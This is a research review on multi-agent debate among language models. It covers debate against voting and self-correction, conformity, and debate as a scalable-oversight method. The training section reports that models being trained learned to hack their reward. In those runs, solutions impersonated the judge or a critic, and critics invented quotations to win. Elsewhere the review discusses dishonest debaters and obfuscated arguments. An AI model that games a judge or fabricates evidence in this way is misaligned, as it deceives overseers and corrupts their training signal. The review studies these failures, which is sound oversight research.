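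Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B on grade-school mathematics, the vote scored 94.3% and two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote did slightly better on arithmetic and debate did slightly better on common-sense questions. When Qwen2.5-7B agents took on different personas, debate beat the vote on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, but did worse on mathematics, 80.3% to 93.7%.

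If belief is a martingale, the agents' average accuracy before voting should stay level from round to round. For Qwen, it stayed close to 80% on medicine and 79% on sentence completion through five rounds. In a more direct test on formal logic, the researchers reran the next round of a sparse debate five times. In six comparisons, the average of the five runs differed from the previous round's result by at most 2.3 points.

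Other results fit the counting model less well. Qwen's average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% after the first round to 40.5% after the fifth, and Llama's on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds. These series also appear to begin after the first exchange, so they omit the biggest change. On arithmetic, Qwen averaged 81.4% when answering alone and 54.0% after one round of debate. A martingale does not explain a drop of that size, so the counting model is at best an approximation, and real debate lowered accuracy on this task.

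### Giving correct answers more influence

The analysis suggests that debate needs some bias towards the truth. Choi and colleagues tried three ways of adding one:

- In the oracle version, an agent that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate.
- In the conformist version, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority of the previous round.
- In the follower version, an agent adopts the previous majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise revises as usual.

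With Qwen2.5-7B and five rounds, ordinary debate averaged 70.8%, the conformist version 75.2%, the follower version 75.8% and the oracle version 82.9%. The oracle version needs the answer key, so it cannot be used in practice. Its score also overstates what better debate could achieve. The oracle version keeps an agent's first correct answer, so even an agent that ignored its peers and guessed again each round would improve.

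The conformist and follower versions do not need the answer key, and both beat ordinary debate, but neither reached the 76.9% achieved by a plain vote over the first answers. Both work by moving agents back towards the majority answer, which a vote selects directly with less computation.

### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that correct and wrong arguments are equally persuasive, since each answer adds one unit of weight whatever its reasoning. In the worked example, if each correct answer added 1.5 units and each wrong one still added 1, the expected belief would rise from 60% to 62.4% in one exchange. If wrong answers were more persuasive, perhaps because they sounded more confident, the expected belief would fall.

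In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with two newer small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. They took saved debates in which some agents had started with the right answer and others with a wrong one. For each question, they kept the agent and its first response fixed and changed only the message from its peers. The message contained correct reasoning, wrong reasoning of the same length, or neutral text. They removed any stated answers from the reasoning.

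Correct reasoning moved the agents towards the truth more than wrong reasoning moved them away from it, on both sets of questions and for both models. An agent that followed any argument equally would have moved as far in either direction. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases. The agents were right only about a third of the time after neutral messages, so many already held a wrong answer and wrong reasoning had less to change. Even so, the result is evidence against treating debate as pure counting.

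The effect on whole debates depended on the model. Zhao and colleagues found no upward drift with the older Qwen2.5-3B. In their tests of Qwen3-4B, which included slightly altered copies of the model as agents, some correct minorities became majorities, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 76.1% to 78.1% after one round, then stayed at about 78%. Other correct minorities disappeared, so the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0% to 79.3% after five rounds.

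Gains from debate are most plausible when agents can check each other's arguments, such as a step in a calculation. If the answer depends on a fact that an agent does not know, a true statement and a false one may look equally convincing to it. Tools would help more, because an agent that runs a program and shares the output gives its peers evidence that does not depend on how many of them agree. But running the program on every candidate answer would provide some of that gain without debate.

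The average belief can also drift when some agents know more than others, even if agents only count answers. Suppose one agent has weights of 90 and 10, and two others have weights of 1 and 1. The first is 90% sure of the correct answer and hard to persuade otherwise, while the others are undecided. One exchange raises the average belief from 63% to an expected 68%, because the undecided agents move towards the informed one. Real agents show some of this behaviour. Du and colleagues found it very hard to talk agents out of facts on which many copies of the model agreed, while unsure agents changed their answers quickly. The same mechanism would spread an error if the agent that was hardest to persuade was wrong.

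Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, make the weights explicit by having agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. They prove that expected belief rises if more confident answers count for more and are also more often correct. Models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained the agents to report confidence accurately and to use it when revising. With Qwen2.5-7B, this version of debate scored 76.9% on MMLU, compared with 72.7% for ordinary debate. A vote, which required no training, scored 76.4%, only half a point lower than the trained version.

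The counting model also leaves out an agent's own reconsideration of the question. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds this to the update as a "private critique" and shows that expected belief rises if training makes the critique favour the truth. The proof also doesn't automatically extend to open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative tasks have no fixed list of answers to count and that the quality of their outputs varies by degree. The theorem's prediction of no gain therefore doesn't apply to such tasks, but experiments are still needed to show whether debate improves the results.

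## When debate among peers helps and when it harms

In a debate, each agent gets a second look at the question and more room to reason as well as its peers' arguments, and the group gets several attempts. Any of these can raise accuracy without an exchange of answers. A fair test therefore uses the same model and the same amount of computation on both sides, and compares debate with simpler uses of that computation:

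- independent sampling followed by a vote, which has the benefit of several attempts
- self-correction, in which each copy revises its answer without seeing the others
- one longer answer, which has more room for reasoning

Only an improvement over all of these is good evidence that the exchange itself helps.

Matching the number of calls does not equalize computation, because debating agents also have to read each other's answers. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave a three-sample vote and a two-agent debate the same limit of 960 generated tokens per question. But on questions that require combining several facts, the median vote by Llama 3.1 8B used 26 tokens and the median debate used 518. The debate also processed more than twice as much input. Limiting total tokens or estimated running time makes the comparison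 stricter.

### Small models debating or working alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten copies of one small model. Each copy answered a question and then revised its answer twice. In debate, it read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning before each revision. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, which helps separate the effect of relevant arguments from the effect of a longer prompt. All three conditions ended with a vote. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which contains grade-school mathematics problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which contains exam questions in five subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

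| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
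| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored below self-correction in every comparison and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. The largest gap was for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where a vote over the first answers scored 27.7%. Two rounds of debate lowered this to 20.7%, while two rounds of self-correction raised it to 48.3%. In 100 of the 300 runs (100 problems, three times each), self-correction succeeded and debate failed. In 56 of those 100, a majority of the agents had the right answer before the debate began.

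Much of the benefit of revising probably came from extra room to reason, because the first prompt asked for no more than four lines. A single copy of Qwen, given ten times the output limit and told to check its work, scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. But a single long answer does not always match debate. On GSM-Hard, it scored 43.5%, compared with 58.8% for debate.

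Self-correction's lead also depended on the settings. With more randomness in the answers, Qwen scored 61.7% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 60.0% with self-correction, a difference small enough to be chance. In a partial repeat on GSM-Hard, the larger Qwen2.5-32B again did better with self-correction (63.0%) than with debate (58.6%). These models are much weaker than current frontier models, which may respond differently to their peers.

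### A larger model with equal running time

Debate did better in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, where Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They allowed each method up to about 20 times the estimated running time of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote is weak evidence that debate is better. Debate's best score also came from a larger set of settings, because the researchers varied both the number of agents and the number of rounds.

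A related method, mixture-of-agents, scored highest at 71.4%. Several copies of the model answer, a second set of copies reads those answers and writes improved ones, and after a few layers a final copy writes a single answer. Each layer reads only the previous layer's answers, so the prompts don't keep growing as they do in a debate. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend a plain vote when the budget is at most three times what a single answer requires.

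In the same study, one copy that repeatedly revised its own answer did worse than one that answered only once. Self-correction succeeded in *The Cost of Consensus*, but it had two advantages there that revision by a single copy lacks. Ten copies revised separately and then voted, and their first answers had been kept short.

### Answers corrected and answers corrupted

A debate can correct wrong answers and corrupt right ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct before the exchange, *r* the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and *v* the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. The change in accuracy is:

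(1 − *p*)*r* − *pv*

If half the answers are correct at first, debate helps whenever *r* is larger than *v*. If 80% are correct, *r* has to be more than four times *v*, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The two rates can therefore be misleading on their own. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and corrupted 12.9% of their right ones. Because somewhat under 60% of their answers were correct at first, those rates mean about eight corrections and seven or eight corruptions per 100 answers. Individual agents thus gained almost nothing overall, although Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the result as a benefit to them that the vote then cancelled.

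Hu and colleagues compared debate with a vote on 300 questions that combine several facts. The table shows how many questions the vote got wrong and debate got right, and the reverse, grouped by how much the three votes agreed.

| The three votes | Llama: questions | Corrected | Corrupted | Ministral: questions | Corrected | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
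| Two against one | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 47 | 37 | 300 | 27 | 33 |

Llama's accuracy was 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate, a net gain of ten questions. Debate and the vote differed in correctness on 84 questions, and debate was right on 47 of them. If either method were equally likely to be right on each of these questions, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. For Ministral, the methods differed on 60 questions, and debate got six fewer right than the vote. The vote and the debate were separate runs, so some of these differences would also appear between two runs of the vote.

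#### Debating only some questions

The last row before the totals suggests using debate only when all three votes differ. The vote was right on only 16% of those questions for Llama and 19% for Ministral, so debate had few right answers to overturn. This rule scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral. Using either voting or debate on every question scored at best 43.7% and 49.0%. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

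Picking the better of the vote and the debate on every question would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%. Part of that gap comes from hindsight, since using the answer key to pick the better of any two noisy attempts would also raise the score. The rest is hard to close because disagreement among the votes helps identify questions where debate is fairly safe, but not the questions that need it. Of the 47 questions that debate corrected for Llama, 31 had a majority for one answer, including 17 where all three votes agreed on a wrong answer.

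Hu and colleagues tried to find such cases by asking Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and then to decide whether to keep or change the answer. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right. The prompt may have caused this by asking only for a reason against the answer. Either way, the replies did not help choose which questions to debate.

### Mixing different models

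Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an exchange between different models could bring in knowledge that one of them lacks. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this could help in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* by having pairs of models look for errors in GPT-4's responses. A judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

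Ordinary debate achieved little of this. The researchers used F2, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.7. A debate in which they tried to reach agreement scored 85.0. When GPT-4o-mini debated the weaker Mistral Small, which scored 55.0 alone, the result was 75.0, well below GPT-4o-mini's own score.

Chen, Niu and colleagues then designed a more collaborative debate. Each agent supports its claims with quotations, which a program checks against the source. Each also points out evidence that the other agent missed and weaknesses in its own case. A judge model reads the exchange and decides. If the agents agree at the start, the system skips the debate.

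Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, this version averaged 83.5, compared with 82.1 for ordinary debate and 81.0 for GPT-4o-mini alone. It also beat a vote over 14 samples from either model, which used about as many tokens. With Mistral Small as GPT-4o-mini's partner, it averaged 79.4, still slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. The collaborative version's lead over GPT-4o-mini was smaller on F1, which gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, at 76.3 to 74.9 in a single run. Because a judge gave the verdict, the result doesn't show that the two models could have settled the question between themselves.

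Weak members can also make strong ones less accurate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weakest model, Mistral 7B. They compared a vote over the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate, on common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), MMLU and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows the accuracy of five of the ten groups before and after debate.

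| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

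Across ten groups and three sets of questions, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, although it used three times as many calls as the vote. Many of the changes are within the margin of error, but the losses for two Llamas and a Mistral are not small. Some groups that combined GPT-4o-mini with weaker models gained accuracy. Even so, GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6% of the MMLU questions correctly with one call, far more than its group with two Llamas did after debating.

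Wunderlich and colleagues found a similar effect with mixture-of-agents. Three copies of Llama 70B scored 70.1%, but adding two 8B copies lowered the score to 67.5%. Mixing models is therefore most likely to help when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes.

### Why agents change their answers

#### Conformity

Wynn and colleagues found that an agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent shared it. Telling agents that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not significantly reduce how often they abandoned right answers, and in many cases they did so more often.

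In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen agents gave the most common answer among their peers in the previous round 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. Showing each agent two peers instead of nine lowered this to 77.2%. These figures include cases where the common answer was right, so they don't measure how often following the group was a mistake.

#### Deference to confidence

Agents may also follow whichever peer sounds most certain, though this is hard to distinguish from following the majority. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed the most confident peer first in each prompt. Qwen's agents gave that peer's answer 79.1% of the time on MMLU-Hard, slightly less often than they gave the majority's, but the two answers were often the same. Many agents also reported the same confidence, so the order of the list was often arbitrary.

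Stated confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers were right anyway. Ministral's agents reported an average confidence of 98 out of 100 after debating GSM-Hard problems, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. Debate also narrowed the confidence gap between right and wrong answers. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, the gap was 4.2 points after self-correction and 1.4 after debate.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) instead measured confidence from token probabilities, in debates about how to score written answers. One agent argued for a score and another criticised the argument. Low confidence identified seriously flawed reasoning fairly well for the first agent (0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much less well for the critic (0.63). An agent that weighted a confident proposal and a confident objection equally would therefore overrate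 the objection.

#### Distraction and drift

A long exchange can also move away from the original question, which Becker and colleagues have called "problem drift". The condition with unrelated reasoning gives some indirect evidence that irrelevant text alone can disrupt a model's work. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 31.3% in that condition and 48.3% when it revised without the unrelated text. Qwen did slightly better with the unrelated reasoning than without it, possibly because that reasoning contained useful examples of arithmetic.

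A debate's length alone is a poor sign of drift. In the study by Hu and colleagues, Llama's debates were about 15% longer when they ended in a wrong answer than in a right one, but harder questions could explain both the length and the errors.

#### Loss of diversity

As agents converge, they can abandon correct answers that only a minority held. At the start, at least one of ten Ministral agents was right on 57.0% of GSM-Hard problems. This share fell to 53.0% after two rounds of debate but rose to 67.0% after two rounds of self-correction. The loss matters because a later vote or judge cannot select an answer that no agent still gives.

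Making the first answers more varied did not prevent this. When Bertalanič and Fortuna increased the randomness of Qwen's output, the average share of agents giving the most common first answer on GSM-Hard fell from 58.4% to 49.5%. After debate, the shares were 83.5% and 82.5% respectively, so almost all the added variety disappeared, and accuracy barely changed.

### Stated agreement and changed positions

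Agents can also argue at length without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. For each reply, a model was told to be friendly, told to be hostile, or given no instruction about tone. Along with the reply, it rated its agreement with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question.

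Tone greatly affected stated agreement. Models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10–19% under hostile ones. Yet when Qian compared each model's first and last answers, the chosen option was the same in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group.

In another test, Qian told one model to oppose its partner's main conclusion. The partner then reported some disagreement in 76.0% of replies, compared with 25.7% in the ordinary debates. But it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. In the main study, most changes of option came with an explicit concession. When a peer disagreed with a model and the model strongly agreed with the criticism, the model always switched options in groups of GPT-5.6 models and switched 55% of the time in mixed groups.

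The survey questions have no correct answers, so these results show how often the models changed position but not whether they should have. The models also agreed with most of each other's messages when they had no instruction about tone, which left them few reasons to switch. The low rate of change is therefore not evidence that current models would resist a wrong majority on a mathematics problem. The results do show that ending a debate when the agents say they agree is risky, because the wording of their instructions can produce that agreement.

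### Conditions that separate gains from losses

The effect of debate depends partly on the type of task. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, debate lowered accuracy for all ten groups on common-sense questions and raised it for six of ten on grade-school mathematics, where agents can check each other's steps. But on the harder college physics questions in MMLU-Hard, where steps can also be checked in principle, debate between small models scored lower than self-correction, by 12.5 points for Qwen and 20.8 for Llama. Debate seems most promising when agents are capable enough to recognise a mistake once a peer points it out.

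When models are already accurate, debate has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted questions by how often single answers were right. Averaged across all their methods, including voting and debate, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on the hardest questions but only from 94.4% to 96.6% on the easiest, with 15 to 20 times the computation of one answer. Even small models now find grade-school mathematics easy. On GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, the collaborative debate designed by Chen, Niu and colleagues scored 90.6% with 16 calls, while a vote among answers from the better of its two models scored 90.8%.

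Low accuracy alone doesn't make debate useful. If all the agents make the same mistake, the exchange contains nothing to correct it. Agents that make different mistakes can learn from each other, provided that the way they settle disagreements favours the right answer.

The decision rule affects whether debate helps or harms. Peer debates usually end with a vote after a fixed number of rounds. Under a consensus rule, the agents instead continue until enough of them agree, so either the minority gives way or the debate runs out of rounds. Wunderlich and colleagues used voting because earlier studies had found it more accurate than other rules on reasoning tasks. Chen, Niu and colleagues found that agents seeking consensus settled their disagreements largely without regard to which side was right. But agents that vote after a debate have already influenced each other. If a system keeps their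 first answers, it can compare a vote on those answers with the final vote and detect when the debate has overturned an early majority.

More rounds of debate rarely helped. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues on MMLU-Pro, accuracy increased with up to four agents and declined beyond that. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more agents. They helped in some other settings, including some with a smaller model, but the highest debate score always came from two rounds. Any compute left after that is usually better used for more independent answers than for more discussion.

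## Debate used to reach a verdict

Debate can also help a judge decide whether an existing answer is right. In judged debate, the judge is usually a person or a weaker model than the debaters. Several judges can instead discuss an output before reaching a verdict. A tournament can also use debate to decide individual matches.

### The 2018 argument

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. Each agent trains to win, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

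The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, the honest debater should win more often, because every false statement gives the opponent something to expose. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, since it only has to recognise a flaw once a debater has pointed it out. The debate can also be much shorter than the full case for an answer. One agent attacks a single point, the other defends it, and the dispute narrows until the judge can check what is left.

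Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob can dispute it.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice divides it | Part that Bob disputes |
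|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. For a range of about a million numbers, the same procedure takes 20 halvings, and the judge still tests only one number. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false subtotal to dispute.

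In complexity theory, a judge that can check a finished solution in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps can handle problems in the class NP. Perfectly played debates let the same kind of judge solve every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and seems to be much larger. The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the researchers present it only as an analogy for debates judged by people. The honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

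The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a small image classifier, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and the honest program won 88.9% of six-pixel debates. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to choose a false digit in advance. The dishonest program couldn't misreport a pixel, whereas debaters who use language can invent evidence.

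### Judges without the source text

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In many studies, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Weaker judges answered questions about the text more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further.

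*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. A tournament judge normally sees both candidates in full, so it has less to gain from quoted evidence.

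Consultancy in which the adviser is assigned a random side is also an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser misleads the judge half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

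### Human judges with prior beliefs

Some questions are hard to judge because people already hold strong views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, read arguments by GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, and then judged the claims again. The table shows their accuracy before and after reading the arguments.

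| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate led to higher final accuracy in both groups, although the difference for sceptics could be due to chance. Single advisers did the most damage when they argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept their answer. Debate also brought the judges' confidence closer to their accuracy, but they remained overconfident.

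*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested less familiar questions about science and technology with 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden text to quote. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed close to chance, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

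An accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two options is still low, but people's confidence was somewhat useful for judging which verdicts to trust. Across the people who read debates in this and a related condition, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold.

Language models did less well as judges in the same study. With no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing at random.

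### When a critic helps a weaker model

A debater who must defend a wrong answer may add misleading text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore let the critic choose its side. A proposer writes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for its answer without a critic.

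The researchers tested the judges on programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
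| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so it had little to contribute. The judges also checked answers less themselves when they had a critic. In reviewed cases where gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and only 16–31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

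Where the critic did help, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from its first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. With only five pairs of models, the experiment can't separate the effect of the critic's advantage over the judge from the effect of the models' general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later update by the same researchers using mathematics problems, concluded that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

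Very weak judges may do better if the advisers resolve their disagreement first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing to win. Compared with debate, this method improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but reduced them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. The conflict in a debate apparently gave the stronger judges useful information that the weakest judge could not use.

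### Training debaters to win

The 2018 argument is about agents trained through debate, so experiments with prompted models test only part of it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models by having them debate themselves about long texts. Model judges became more accurate when they read debates by the trained models. Training single advisers to persuade a judge had no such effect.

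Google DeepMind later tested whether debate could make a judge's verdicts safer to train on. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the solutions, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to fool the judge. About 30% of the way through training, around 90% of the model's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

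In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed near its peak. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but stability matters more when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

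The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became very long and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply in a further round made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics in its replies.

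In a side experiment, the model exploited the judge faster when the judge was given two solutions at once, without a critic, than when it was given one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The pairwise comparisons used in tournaments may therefore be easier to exploit under training, even if they are more accurate on ordinary candidates.

### Where the argument fails

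#### Persuasion that outruns truth

Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues worried about people who judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge doesn't. Even the digit classifier they used as a judge had weaknesses. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Stronger debaters can look for such weaknesses as well as better evidence.

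#### Rebuttals the judge can't use

A correct rebuttal does little to help a judge who can't follow it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, with a judge who doesn't know most of the terms. The debaters would have to continue until they reached an inference simple enough for that judge to check. A strict length limit could end the debate before that point, leaving the judge to decide based on style or reputation.

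Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a critic to convince the judge, a weaker model, of the true verdict, rewarding it according to the answer key. The critic improved slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it acted as the judge. Its difficulty was therefore in persuading the weaker model of verdicts that the critic could work out itself.

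#### Flaws that neither side can locate

In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. In a longer argument, he may not know where the error is. Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 steps, of which 99 are true and one is false, and finding the false step would take more computation than either debater has. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but a step he picks at random has only a 1% chance of being the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so building the argument can be much easier than refuting it.

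*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of naming the false one. In the example, he could give every step a probability of 99%. To show that one of these estimates is wrong, Alice would have to tell the false step from the true ones, which she can't do either. If she divides a step again and hides another flaw, Bob can answer in the same way.

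The guarantee assumes the argument is stable, meaning small errors in the estimates do not greatly change the conclusion. A chain that needs all 100 of its steps to be true is unstable. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. Bob could therefore undermine a sound chain by setting each probability slightly too low, and Alice might be unable to prove any single estimate wrong. An honest prover needs an argument that can survive such errors, perhaps because several lines of evidence support the same conclusion. For some true claims, the prover may not be able to find such an argument.

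### Panels of judges that deliberate

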